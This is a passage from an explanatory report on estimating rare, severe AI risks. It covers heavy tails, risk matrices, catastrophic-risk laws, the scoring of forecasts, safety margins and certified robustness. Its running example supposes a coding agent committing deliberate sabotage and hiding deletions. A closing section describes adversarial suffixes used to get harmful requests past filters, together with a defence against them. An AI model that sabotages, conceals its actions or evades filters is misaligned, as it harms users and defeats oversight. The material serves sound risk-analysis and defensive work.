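The table applies the formula to the coding agent, using the upper limit of 1,200 unseen severe failures a year.

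| Size of loss, in dollars | Yearly chance at exponent 2 | At exponent 1.5 | At exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 million | 3% | 35% | 97% |
| Above 100 million | 0.03% | 1.3% | 24% |
| Above 1 billion | 0.0003% | 0.04% | 2.2% |

If a loss of 100 million dollars would bankrupt the company, its yearly chance of bankruptcy is about 1 in 3,300 with an exponent of 2 and about 1 in 4 with an exponent of 1.1. Both cases have the same number of failures, so the difference comes entirely from the exponent, which nobody has measured.

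*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore allows a figure for tail losses only where assessors can defend the distribution behind it. Otherwise they work out a stressed loss by describing a severe but plausible scenario, listing its assumptions, and asking whether the organisation could withstand it. This requires no probability, but somebody has to think of the scenario first, and Carpenter and colleagues want to organise that work.

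Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that these grids can rank risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which one source spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, so the weekly leak would rank higher because each leak is larger. But the small spills add up to about 52 pounds a week, five times as much.

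Risk matrices do worst when the more severe failures are also the rarer ones, which is common. Suppose a matrix divides probability at 50 percent a year and severity at 500,000 dollars, and rates a failure medium if it is above only one of these lines and low if it is below both. A failure with a 60 percent chance and a cost of 150,000 dollars rates medium, as does one with a 15 percent chance and a cost of 600,000 dollars. Each has an expected loss of 90,000 dollars. A failure with a 40 percent chance and a cost of 350,000 dollars rates low, although its expected loss is 140,000 dollars. A random ranking can beat the matrix in such cases, according to the blog Eight to Late's (2009) account of Cox's proof. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu checked this against real data on infections from blood transfusions. They confirmed the problem but found its practical extent limited, and they still considered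 matrices useful for starting a discussion.

Heavy tails cause a separate problem, because the top severity band usually has no upper limit. In a Pareto distribution with exponent $\alpha > 1$, losses above any threshold average $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times that threshold. In a band labelled "over 10 million dollars", the average loss is 20 million at an exponent of 2 and 110 million at 1.1, but both get the same severity rating.

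### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about rare, extreme outcomes can dominate any calculation of expected value, however much data people have. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen dangers with worst cases comparable to that of global warming.

Weitzman's argument begins with how people value losses. A dollar matters more to someone who has few left, and economists measure how much more with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, $\eta$. Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value. With $\eta = 2$, losing 99 percent of one's consumption is 99 times as bad as losing half, although it is only about twice as much money.

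Next, he supposes that the growth of consumption follows a bell curve whose spread nobody knows. Analysts estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. If they knew it exactly, extreme events would be fantastically rare. But they have to average over all the spreads that the data still allow, and this gives a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a heavier tail. They then weight each outcome by the value of an extra unit of consumption in that outcome:

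$$E[M] = \beta \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\, dy$$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, $f(y)$ is its probability density, and $\beta$ is a discount for time. $E[M]$ is how much consumption people would give up today for one extra unit guaranteed in the future. As $y$ falls towards minus infinity, which represents total ruin, $e^{-\eta y}$ grows exponentially while $f(y)$ shrinks only as a power of $|y|$, so the integral is infinite. More observations make the tail of $f(y)$ thinner, but the integral remains infinite for any finite number of them.

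Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that real societies do not place infinite value on avoiding ruin. A society that did so would pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Real societies accept a tiny risk of destruction when preventing it would be prohibitively expensive, so the value they place on avoiding ruin must be finite. The infinity also disappears if the uncertain quantity has an upper limit, and Nordhaus used ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12 degrees Celsius.

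He also measured past collapses of national economies and found tail exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5. He calculated that at an exponent of 3, the infinite result would require a risk aversion of at least 4, twice Weitzman's value. But these collapses happened in individual countries while the rest of the world carried on, so they are weak evidence about a global catastrophe.

Weitzman had already conceded that a bound removes the infinity, but he thought the choice of bound would then determine the answer. In his example, society faces a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe and values its survival at 1,000 times its yearly consumption per person. It would give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid the risk. If it valued survival at 100 times consumption, roughly the usual figure for one human life, it would give up 33 percent. If the coding agent's losses have a tail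 exponent of 0.8, their average also depends on the bound. The average is 1.6 million dollars if any single loss is capped at 1 billion dollars, and 7 million if the cap is 1 trillion.

Nordhaus suggests including rarer and rarer events in the calculation to see whether the average loss settles. At an exponent of 2, the coding agent's average loss is within 500 dollars of its final value once the calculation includes losses up to 10 million dollars. At an exponent of 0.8, it never settles. When the average doesn't settle, the company needs a reason to believe that losses are capped at a particular amount. It can sometimes design the system to create a cap. If each copy of the agent can reach only one customer's files, a failure in one copy can cost no more than that customer can lose, though a flaw common to all copies would break this limit.

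The dismal theorem could also be used to block almost any new technology, since most have a worst case that someone can describe. Weitzman asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and he proposed judging each case by how much is known about its tail. He worried less about asteroids and genetically modified crops than about the climate, because astronomers know asteroids' orbits and past collision rates, and evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes. By that standard, a new kind of AI agent is closer to the climate, because it has neither a long record nor an established theory that limits the damage. That is a reason for more caution, but the theorem does not determine how much. Nordhaus adds that an enormous expected loss matters to a decision only if one of the available choices would change it.

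### Harm that cannot be undone

The sum also gives recoverable and irreversible harm the same weight if the losses are equal. The company can restore deleted files from a backup and replace leaked passwords, but it cannot recall medical records that thieves have copied or bring back someone who died because hospital software failed. When harm is recoverable, people can learn from the mistake and correct it. Weitzman wrote that the chance to make such corrections might justify less caution, but noted that the climate responds over centuries, so much of the damage is unavoidable by the time anyone measures it. A developer that can withdraw a model quickly has a better chance to correct its mistakes.

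Precautions can be irreversible too, because a society cannot recover what it spends on a safeguard that proves unnecessary. The direct damage from a catastrophe may also be only part of the harm. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about 100 billion dollars of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. They note that the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 froze construction and grounded aircraft.

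### Where laws draw the line

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
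- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The casualty figure seems to have come from negotiation. An earlier California State Assembly analysis describes a version of the bill that set the threshold at 100 people. New York's original law also used 100, but legislators lowered it in 2026 to match California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislators also removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. Illinois has since adopted a nearly identical definition, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center use the same figures to define a major AI-enabled terrorist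 attack, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and lets them choose the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose one. It does not forbid a model that exceeds these thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy.

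The law also excludes information that a model gives out if people can find it publicly in much the same form. This makes it partly a test of added risk, the difference a model makes, as opposed to total risk, which includes harm that would have happened anyway. *R-BED* writes the difference as

$$L_{\text{incr}} = L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{baseline}}$$

The result can be negative. If human programmers doing the same million tasks would cause $900,000 of deletions and leaks a month, the coding agent's $700,000 is an improvement of $200,000. But this compares only the average losses from measured failures. Thousands of human programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same afternoon, as copies of the agent might, so the agent could have a lower average loss but a higher chance of a billion-dollar loss. The company should also compare the two exceedance curves.

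The choice of baseline also matters when several developers sell similar models. Each could argue that its model adds no risk because a user could get the same help from a competitor. SB 53 blocks this argument for publicly available information by counting only sources "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model).

A fixed threshold covers only one point on the exceedance curve. A hundred incidents with 20 deaths each would kill 2,000 people without crossing it, and an incident that killed 51 people would count the same as one that killed a million. The law gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material". Its yearly review covers the definitions of the models and developers it applies to, but not the casualty and dollar thresholds. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes only foreseeable risks of listed kinds, so a disaster of an unlisted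 kind could fall outside it however many people it killed.

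## How accurate are expert and AI estimates of rare failures?

The coding agent's table still has no measured rate for deliberate sabotage. The invented underwriters estimated one act in 500 million tasks, but the company cannot confirm that figure by testing. Weather forecasters learn how far to trust their estimates because they find out the next day whether it rained, while people who estimate rare failures may wait a lifetime to find out whether they were right. Their accuracy has to be judged from how well they answer questions whose answers become known, and from how past estimates of rare disasters turned out.

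### Scoring a forecaster

Suppose three forecasters estimate, at the start of each month, the probability that the agent will leak credentials more than once that month. This happens in six of 20 months. Ana says 30 percent every month. Ben has noticed that leaks are more common when many customers are moving their systems. He says 50 percent in ten busy months, five of which have more than one leak, and 10 percent in ten quiet months, one of which does. Carla sorts the months as Ben does, but says 90 percent for the busy months and 1 percent for the quiet ones.

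Ana and Ben are both calibrated, because their events happen as often as they say. Ben's forecasts are more useful, since they separate bad months from good ones. The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability $s$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} (s_t - o_t)^2$$

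The logarithmic score is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

| Forecaster | Busy months | Quiet months | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Carla | 90% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.84 |

Carla can tell the months apart and Ana can't, yet Carla scores worse because she is overconfident.

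Both scores reward honesty. If an event's true probability is $p$, a forecaster who states $s$ can expect a Brier score of

$$(s-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $s$ equals $p$. The formula also explains why the Brier score is a poor judge of rare events. Suppose the true probability is 1 percent and the forecaster says 0.1 percent. The tenfold error adds 0.000081 to an unavoidable 0.0099, less than a hundredth. Under the logarithmic score the same error adds 0.014 to an unavoidable 0.056, which is a quarter. A forecaster who calls an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens.

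### How many forecasts a check takes

Even with a better score, checking estimates of rare events takes many forecasts, because few of the events happen. Suppose an expert gives a 1 percent chance to each of many independent events that really happen 2 percent of the time. After 100 forecasts, the checker should expect two events where the expert's estimates imply one, a difference too small to show that the expert is wrong. After 800 forecasts, the checker should expect 16 events instead of 8. A checker who doubts the expert whenever 13 or more events occur will correctly doubt this expert about 81 percent of the time, and will wrongly doubt a calibrated one about 6 percent of the time.

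The figure of 800 comes from the fact that counts of rare events typically vary by about the square root of their average. To keep false alarms near 5 percent and catch a twofold error 80 percent of the time, the gap between the two averages, $np$ and $2np$, has to cover 1.64 standard deviations of the first count and 0.84 of the second:

$$np = 1.64\sqrt{np} + 0.84\sqrt{2np}$$

This gives $np \approx 8$, so catching a twofold error takes about $8/p$ forecasts. Telling a true rate of 0.2 percent from a stated rate of 0.1 percent takes about 8,000 forecasts. If the stated sabotage rate is one act in 500 million tasks, the same check takes about 4 billion tasks, or 333 years of the agent's work.

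Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. If the true rate is ten times the stated 1 percent, 30 forecasts give the checker about the same chance of noticing. But all these counts assume that the events are independent. Eight hundred forecasts about customers who use the same model could all come true on the same day, and would then provide little more evidence than one.

People also estimate tiny probabilities poorly. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reports that judges tend to overestimate rare events. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post on plans for a forecasting tournament about extinction risks, describes people mostly ignoring a very unlikely event until asked about it, then giving it too much weight. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a public survey linked to that tournament, people's estimates were about six orders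 of magnitude lower when they answered in odds, alongside examples such as an asteroid strike, than when they answered in percentages.

### The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

In a few engineering cases, people recorded an estimate of the probability of failure that can be compared with what later happened. After the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Managers said about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

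NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two. The chance of two or more losses was about 39 percent if the engineers' risk estimate was right, and about one in a million if the managers' was. Over the 135 flights, the Brier score hardly separates the two estimates, at 0.0148 for the managers and 0.0146 for the engineers (lower is better). The logarithmic score separates them more clearly, at 0.17 and 0.08 respectively.

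The managers' figure was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, so two accidents were enough to reject it. Those accidents can't show that the engineers were right, and for the early flights the engineers were probably wrong too. In 2011 NASA used what it had learned since to estimate that the risk on each of the first 25 flights was about 1 in 10. At that rate, the 24 safe flights before *Challenger* had only about an 8 percent chance of happening. The managers had been lucky, and they could not have distinguished that luck from safety by looking at the flight record alone.

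The managers could have discovered their mistake before an accident by checking the record of earlier rockets. Feynman reported that 121 of about 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or 1 in 24. Improvements could justify a lower estimate for the Shuttle, but hardly one 4,000 times lower. For the coding agent, the nearest equivalent would be the record of earlier agents, or of human programmers with the same access.

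The estimate for nuclear reactors was more accurate. The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and there have been three core-melt accidents in about 15,000. If the estimate was right, the chance of three or more accidents was about 4 percent, so the estimate was probably too low. But at 95 percent confidence, three accidents are compatible with any rate from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 reactor-years, a range of about fourteenfold after some sixty years of nuclear power. Counting melted reactors instead of accidents would raise the observed rate, since three reactors melted at Fukushima.

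The study's analysts had broken the accident into parts with known failure rates, whereas the Shuttle managers had no such calculation behind their number. That probably explains much of the difference, though two cases are too few to prove it.

### Experts on AI and biological risk

There is no comparable record for AI, so researchers ask experts. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. It also asked 22 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Participants in both groups said how their answers would change if AI models gained particular abilities or if governments and companies took particular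 precautions.

The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies guarded against jailbreaks and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

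Most participants expected the virology result after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had achieved it by April 2025, a few months after they answered. The experts' own figures implied that the risk was now 1.5 percent. However, when the institute asked a different group later that year about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, the median answer was again 0.3 percent. The second group had not made the earlier forecast, so nobody contradicted themselves. Still, a conditional forecast seems to be a weak guide to what experts will believe when the condition comes true.

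The second survey's forecasts can be checked against a trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report 77 people's forecasts of the results.

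| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. Virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, though the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about what newer ones can do.

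Experts in this field had underestimated how soon AI would reach a given result on a test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. These errors don't show whether the 0.3 percent estimate is too high or too low. The middle half of the 77 forecasters' answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 percent and the answers moved closer together, but forecasters who have seen each other's answers may agree more without being more accurate.

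Waiting will not settle the question either, because it would take about 280 years to tell a yearly risk of 1.5 percent from one of 0.3 percent with the same error rates as before.

A separate model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgment and reaches a similar result. If AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. It is somewhat reassuring that both estimates show a five- or sixfold increase in risk. But the two groups of experts read the same literature and lack the same data, so they could be making the same mistake. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of recorded breaches, whereas attempts at sophisticated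 modern biological attacks are so rare that there is effectively no record to consult.

### Building an estimate out of smaller ones

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, followed *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) to build nine scenario models from the better data on cyberattacks. Each model is a chain like the fault tree for lost data. It multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success at each step of an attack, and the damage. The baseline values describe attackers without AI.

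Experts then estimate how AI changes each value. A typical question is how likely a group of criminals would be to complete a step if they had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a stated difficulty. Each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess, a lower and an upper limit, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those limits. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again. A computer draws each value at random from the experts' distributions, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution for the total damage.

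Nine experts did this for one scenario, in which ransomware criminals attack a small business. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about 10,000 dollars. To cover more scenarios, SaferAI had language models play the experts. In the one scenario where it could compare them, the models' probabilities were reasonably close to the humans', but their estimates of the number of attackers and the amount of damage were more conservative. Some participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were uneasy about simulated experts, because there is little evidence yet that they are accurate.

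The calculation assumes that the values are independent, so Cox's objection to multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence applies here too. Attacks that cost victims more are usually more profitable, for example, and profit attracts more criminals. The error grows with the number of linked factors. Suppose a model has ten factors, and each is equally likely to take a low value or one three times as high. If all ten rise and fall together, the average damage is about 29 times what the independent calculation gives, and the chance of the worst case is 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 1,024. Dependence can also make the estimate too high, for instance if companies that suffer heavy losses improve their defences and later attacks fail.

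Statistical tools called copulas can represent these links. SaferAI did not use them because the experts would also have had to estimate the links, and poor estimates could do more harm than leaving the links out. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, had complained that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such links. SaferAI has not yet compared its models' output with real incidents.

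Critics of this approach would ask experts directly how much damage to expect, since experts who consider the whole question can account for how criminals pursue profit and how defenders react. They argue that if experts agree on every small question but disagree about the total, splitting up the question has only moved their disagreement to the structure of the model. SaferAI's researchers reply that experts answering one broad question often have different scenarios in mind, and that a total alone doesn't help a defender decide what to fix. Both sides can be right, so for the coding agent, the company could ask for both the total and the parts and treat any large gap between them as a sign that one omits something.

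### AI models as forecasters

AI models have recently become good at forecasting in general. On the website Metaculus, people and programs predict the answers to hundreds of questions about politics, economics and science. In September 2026 an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

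Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional human forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the humans led by an average of 0.26 points, so they gave the actual outcomes about 0.3 percent more probability than the bots did. This gap could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the humans led by 20 points, or about 22 percent more probability.

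In July 2026 the organisation behind the biology study reached a similar conclusion from its own benchmark, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the result depends on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In spring 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported Brier scores of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI on questions from prediction markets. By July, one AI system ranked above the superforecasters on such questions.

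Forecasting contests between humans and bots give little evidence of how well either can estimate the risk of rare failures. The answer was yes to about a third of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament. Humans and bots both answered 99 questions, and even if each had been about an event with a 1 percent chance, we would expect only about one of the events to happen. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the Metaculus questions are all short-term.

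One practical advantage of AI forecasters is that they are easier to test on past events. A tester can give a model only the information available before an event, ask for a forecast, and repeat the process with different instructions, whereas a person who knows the outcome cannot forget it. Producing 8,000 forecasts this way is easy, provided that the model did not learn the outcomes in training. Finding 8,000 comparable past situations, including a few disasters, is much harder. For the coding agent, the company could ask a forecaster to predict which kinds of ordinary failure will appear next month and how often, and could check hundreds of such predictions a year against its logs. Good scores on these predictions would be a weak reason to trust the forecaster's estimates of sabotage risk.

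Risk estimates also depend on how quickly AI improves, which forecasters have mostly underestimated. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark of hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. He had given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by the end of 2027. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

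One event coming true after a 7 percent forecast proves little, since about one in 14 such events should. The shared direction of the errors is more informative, but these forecasts all depended on one trend, so they are closer to a handful of independent tests than to dozens. Forecasters have done well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, against an actual 40.7 percent, although forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Anyone who uses an estimate such as "the risk is 1.5 percent once AI can do this" should probably assume that AI will be able to do it sooner than the same experts expect.

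### Weighting experts by test questions

When experts' estimates differ 200-fold, the company has to decide whom to believe. The virologists' forecasts suggest that seniority is a poor guide. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts' estimates by their measured performance. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites his 1991 work as the source of this approach and describes such protocols as standard in high-stakes fields.

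The experts answer the question of interest along with test questions whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives the three values that they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. Over 20 test questions, a calibrated expert should expect the truth to fall below the lowest value once, between the lowest and middle values nine times, between the middle and highest values nine times, and above the highest value once.

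The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. It uses the statistic

$$2\sum_{i=1}^{4} n_i \ln\frac{n_i}{20\,p_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of true answers in interval $i$ and $p_i$ is the expected share, 0.05 or 0.45. The statistic is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch, and a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts it into a probability.

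| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 |
| Second | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| Third | 6, 4, 4, 6 | about 1 in a million |

The third expert's ranges missed the true value 12 times out of 20, when they should have missed twice. An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. If the second expert's information score is twice the first's, the first expert gets about 82 percent of the weight, the second 18 percent and the third none.

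The method works best when the test questions resemble the real one. The coding agent's company can ask how many datasets the agent deleted last quarter or how long a leaked password stayed active, but it can't ask twenty questions about past sabotage. An expert who is honest about uncertainty on everyday failures may still be wrong about deliberate ones, because the causes are different.

The forecasts of the laboratory trial allow a rough check of how much weighting forecasters by performance would change the estimates. Parry and colleagues selected the 15 people who did best on 12 questions with known answers. This group's median estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak was 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for everyone. The middle half of the group's answers still ran from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, an approximately 70-fold range, so selecting the best forecasters narrowed the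 range less than one might hope. Selection would help more in a group where some members are badly overconfident.

### Is a doubtful number worse than no number?

Some people conclude that nobody should put numbers on such risks, because a number looks like a measurement and people repeat it without the reasons behind it. The Shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 made a dangerous vehicle look safe. In September 2026 the public discovered that AI researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the reaction as an online panic, set off by a departing Anthropic researcher's post with over 110 million views. Few readers could have known how loosely such odds are defined, or that nobody can check them.

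The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a number use one anyway. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), making a decision means implicitly forecasting what is likely to happen. Suppose the coding agent earns 2 million dollars a month after the company has paid for the measured failures, and an act of sabotage would cost 20 million. Releasing the agent is then profitable on average only if sabotage happens less than once every ten months, or once in 10 million tasks. A company that releases it is acting as if the rate were lower than that, even if no one has stated a rate.

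The reply is right about this, but it proves less than it seems to. The decision implies a limit that the rate has to stay below, not the rate itself. An expert's estimate is useful if it is reliable enough to show whether the true rate is below that limit. Suppose estimates of sabotage ranged from 1 in 5 billion tasks to 1 in 25 million, a 200-fold spread like that of the outbreak estimates. All of them are below the limit of 1 in 10 million, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision unless the experts share a mistake. If the agent earned only 200,000 dollars a month, the limit would be 1 in 100 million tasks, and some estimates would be above it and others below.

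Estimating a risk can also be useful when the total is wrong, because the work can show which causes matter most. The Reactor Safety Study found that most of the danger came from small leaks and minor faults rather than the enormous pipe breaks that regulators had worried about. Four years later, at Three Mile Island, pumps stopped, a relief valve stuck open, and a minor fault grew into a core melt. The study had not modelled the operators' mistakes that made the accident worse, and its total was probably too low, but anyone who had acted on its ranking of causes would have focused on the right kind of fault. The Shuttle managers gave only a total, which did not show which causes to focus on.

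Numerical estimates do harm mainly when people treat them as a reason to stop looking for failures. The company could reduce that danger by recording who made each estimate, how they reached it, and how they scored on questions with known answers. If some estimates are above the limit and others are below it, averaging them would not settle whether the risk is acceptable. The company would do better to change the agent's permissions until even the highest credible estimate is below the limit.

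## How far can a safety margin replace a missing probability?

If the company narrows the agent's permissions until even the highest credible estimate of sabotage is acceptable, it creates a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the expected operating point and the point of failure. Engineers used margins long before they calculated probabilities of failure. An engineer who expects a loaded lift to weigh one tonne might hang it from cables that break at ten tonnes. The spare strength covers overcrowding, rust, weak steel and mistakes in the engineer's calculations. The engineer doesn't have to work out how likely each of these is, or even think of them all.

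The company can do the same with its backups. Suppose customers usually notice missing data within two days, and the company keeps backups for 30. The other 28 days allow for delays caused by a long holiday, a broken alert, or an agent that hides what it deleted. They protect against any cause of delay, including those the analyst left out when estimating the loss rate.

Every safety margin protects along one scale, such as weight or time, and doesn't help against a failure that doesn't move along that scale. Keeping extra backups, for example, doesn't help if the agent can delete them. A company that relies on margins can do without the probability of each failure, but it still has to guess which scales matter.

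The company also has to choose the size of its safety margin. The lessons of two fatal accidents raised the estimated risk of the Space Shuttle's early flights about fivefold. If the company multiplied its measured harm of $700,000 a month by five, it would plan for $3.5 million a month. But that factor comes from the Shuttle, and AI agents have no comparable record.

### Distance from a dangerous ability

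AI developers rely on safety margins for some of the risks they find hardest to estimate. They check whether a model has the abilities that a catastrophe would require, and plan to add safeguards before it gains them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of the policies set capability thresholds, which the companies compare with test results.

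Suppose an agent that scores 80 percent on a test of breaking into computer networks would be dangerous, and the coding agent scores 50. The margin looks like 30 points. But a score shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and better instructions, better tools or more computing time might raise it to 65. The real margin is

$$M = D - (s + e)$$

where $D$ is the dangerous score, $s$ the measured score and $e$ an allowance for abilities that testing failed to draw out. Here it is 15 points. Testers can estimate part of $e$ by working harder on the model and seeing how much the score rises, but outsiders may work harder still.

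For this reason, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) calls for tests with added software and computing power. DeepMind may also use its own rate of progress to judge an AI system's ability to do AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into that research than it does.

A capability margin covers every misuse that needs the capability, including misuse nobody has described. But DeepMind sets its thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, so a model far below all of them could still be dangerous through a path nobody foresaw. Test points also measure ability unevenly, and one modest improvement to the model might use up the whole 15-point margin.

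### Certified tolerance to altered inputs

An attacker can sometimes change an AI system's answer by altering its input very slightly, for instance by adjusting the colours in a photograph. For some systems, engineers can prove that no alteration below a certain size will have this effect. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) describe a method for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The engineers add random noise to many copies of a picture, let the classifier label each copy, and take the most common label. If the classifier gives that label to at least a fraction $p$ of noisy copies, where $p$ is more than a half, no alteration smaller than

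$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of an alteration is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, with each colour value as a coordinate between 0 and 1.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $r$ is 0.64. An attacker could use all of that distance to change a single colour value. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it would change each value by less than half of one of the usual 256 brightness steps. The guarantee is therefore narrow, but it covers every alteration within that distance, including ones that no attacker has invented. It has a small, stated chance of error because engineers estimate $p$ by sampling. It also shows only that the label stays the same, not that the label is correct.

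*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) gives a similar guarantee for text. Attackers sometimes add odd text to a harmful request to get it past a filter. To guard against up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) added at the end, the paper's filter checks the whole request, then checks it with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20. It blocks the request if any version looks harmful. One of those versions is the original request, so the filter blocks the altered request whenever it would have blocked the original.

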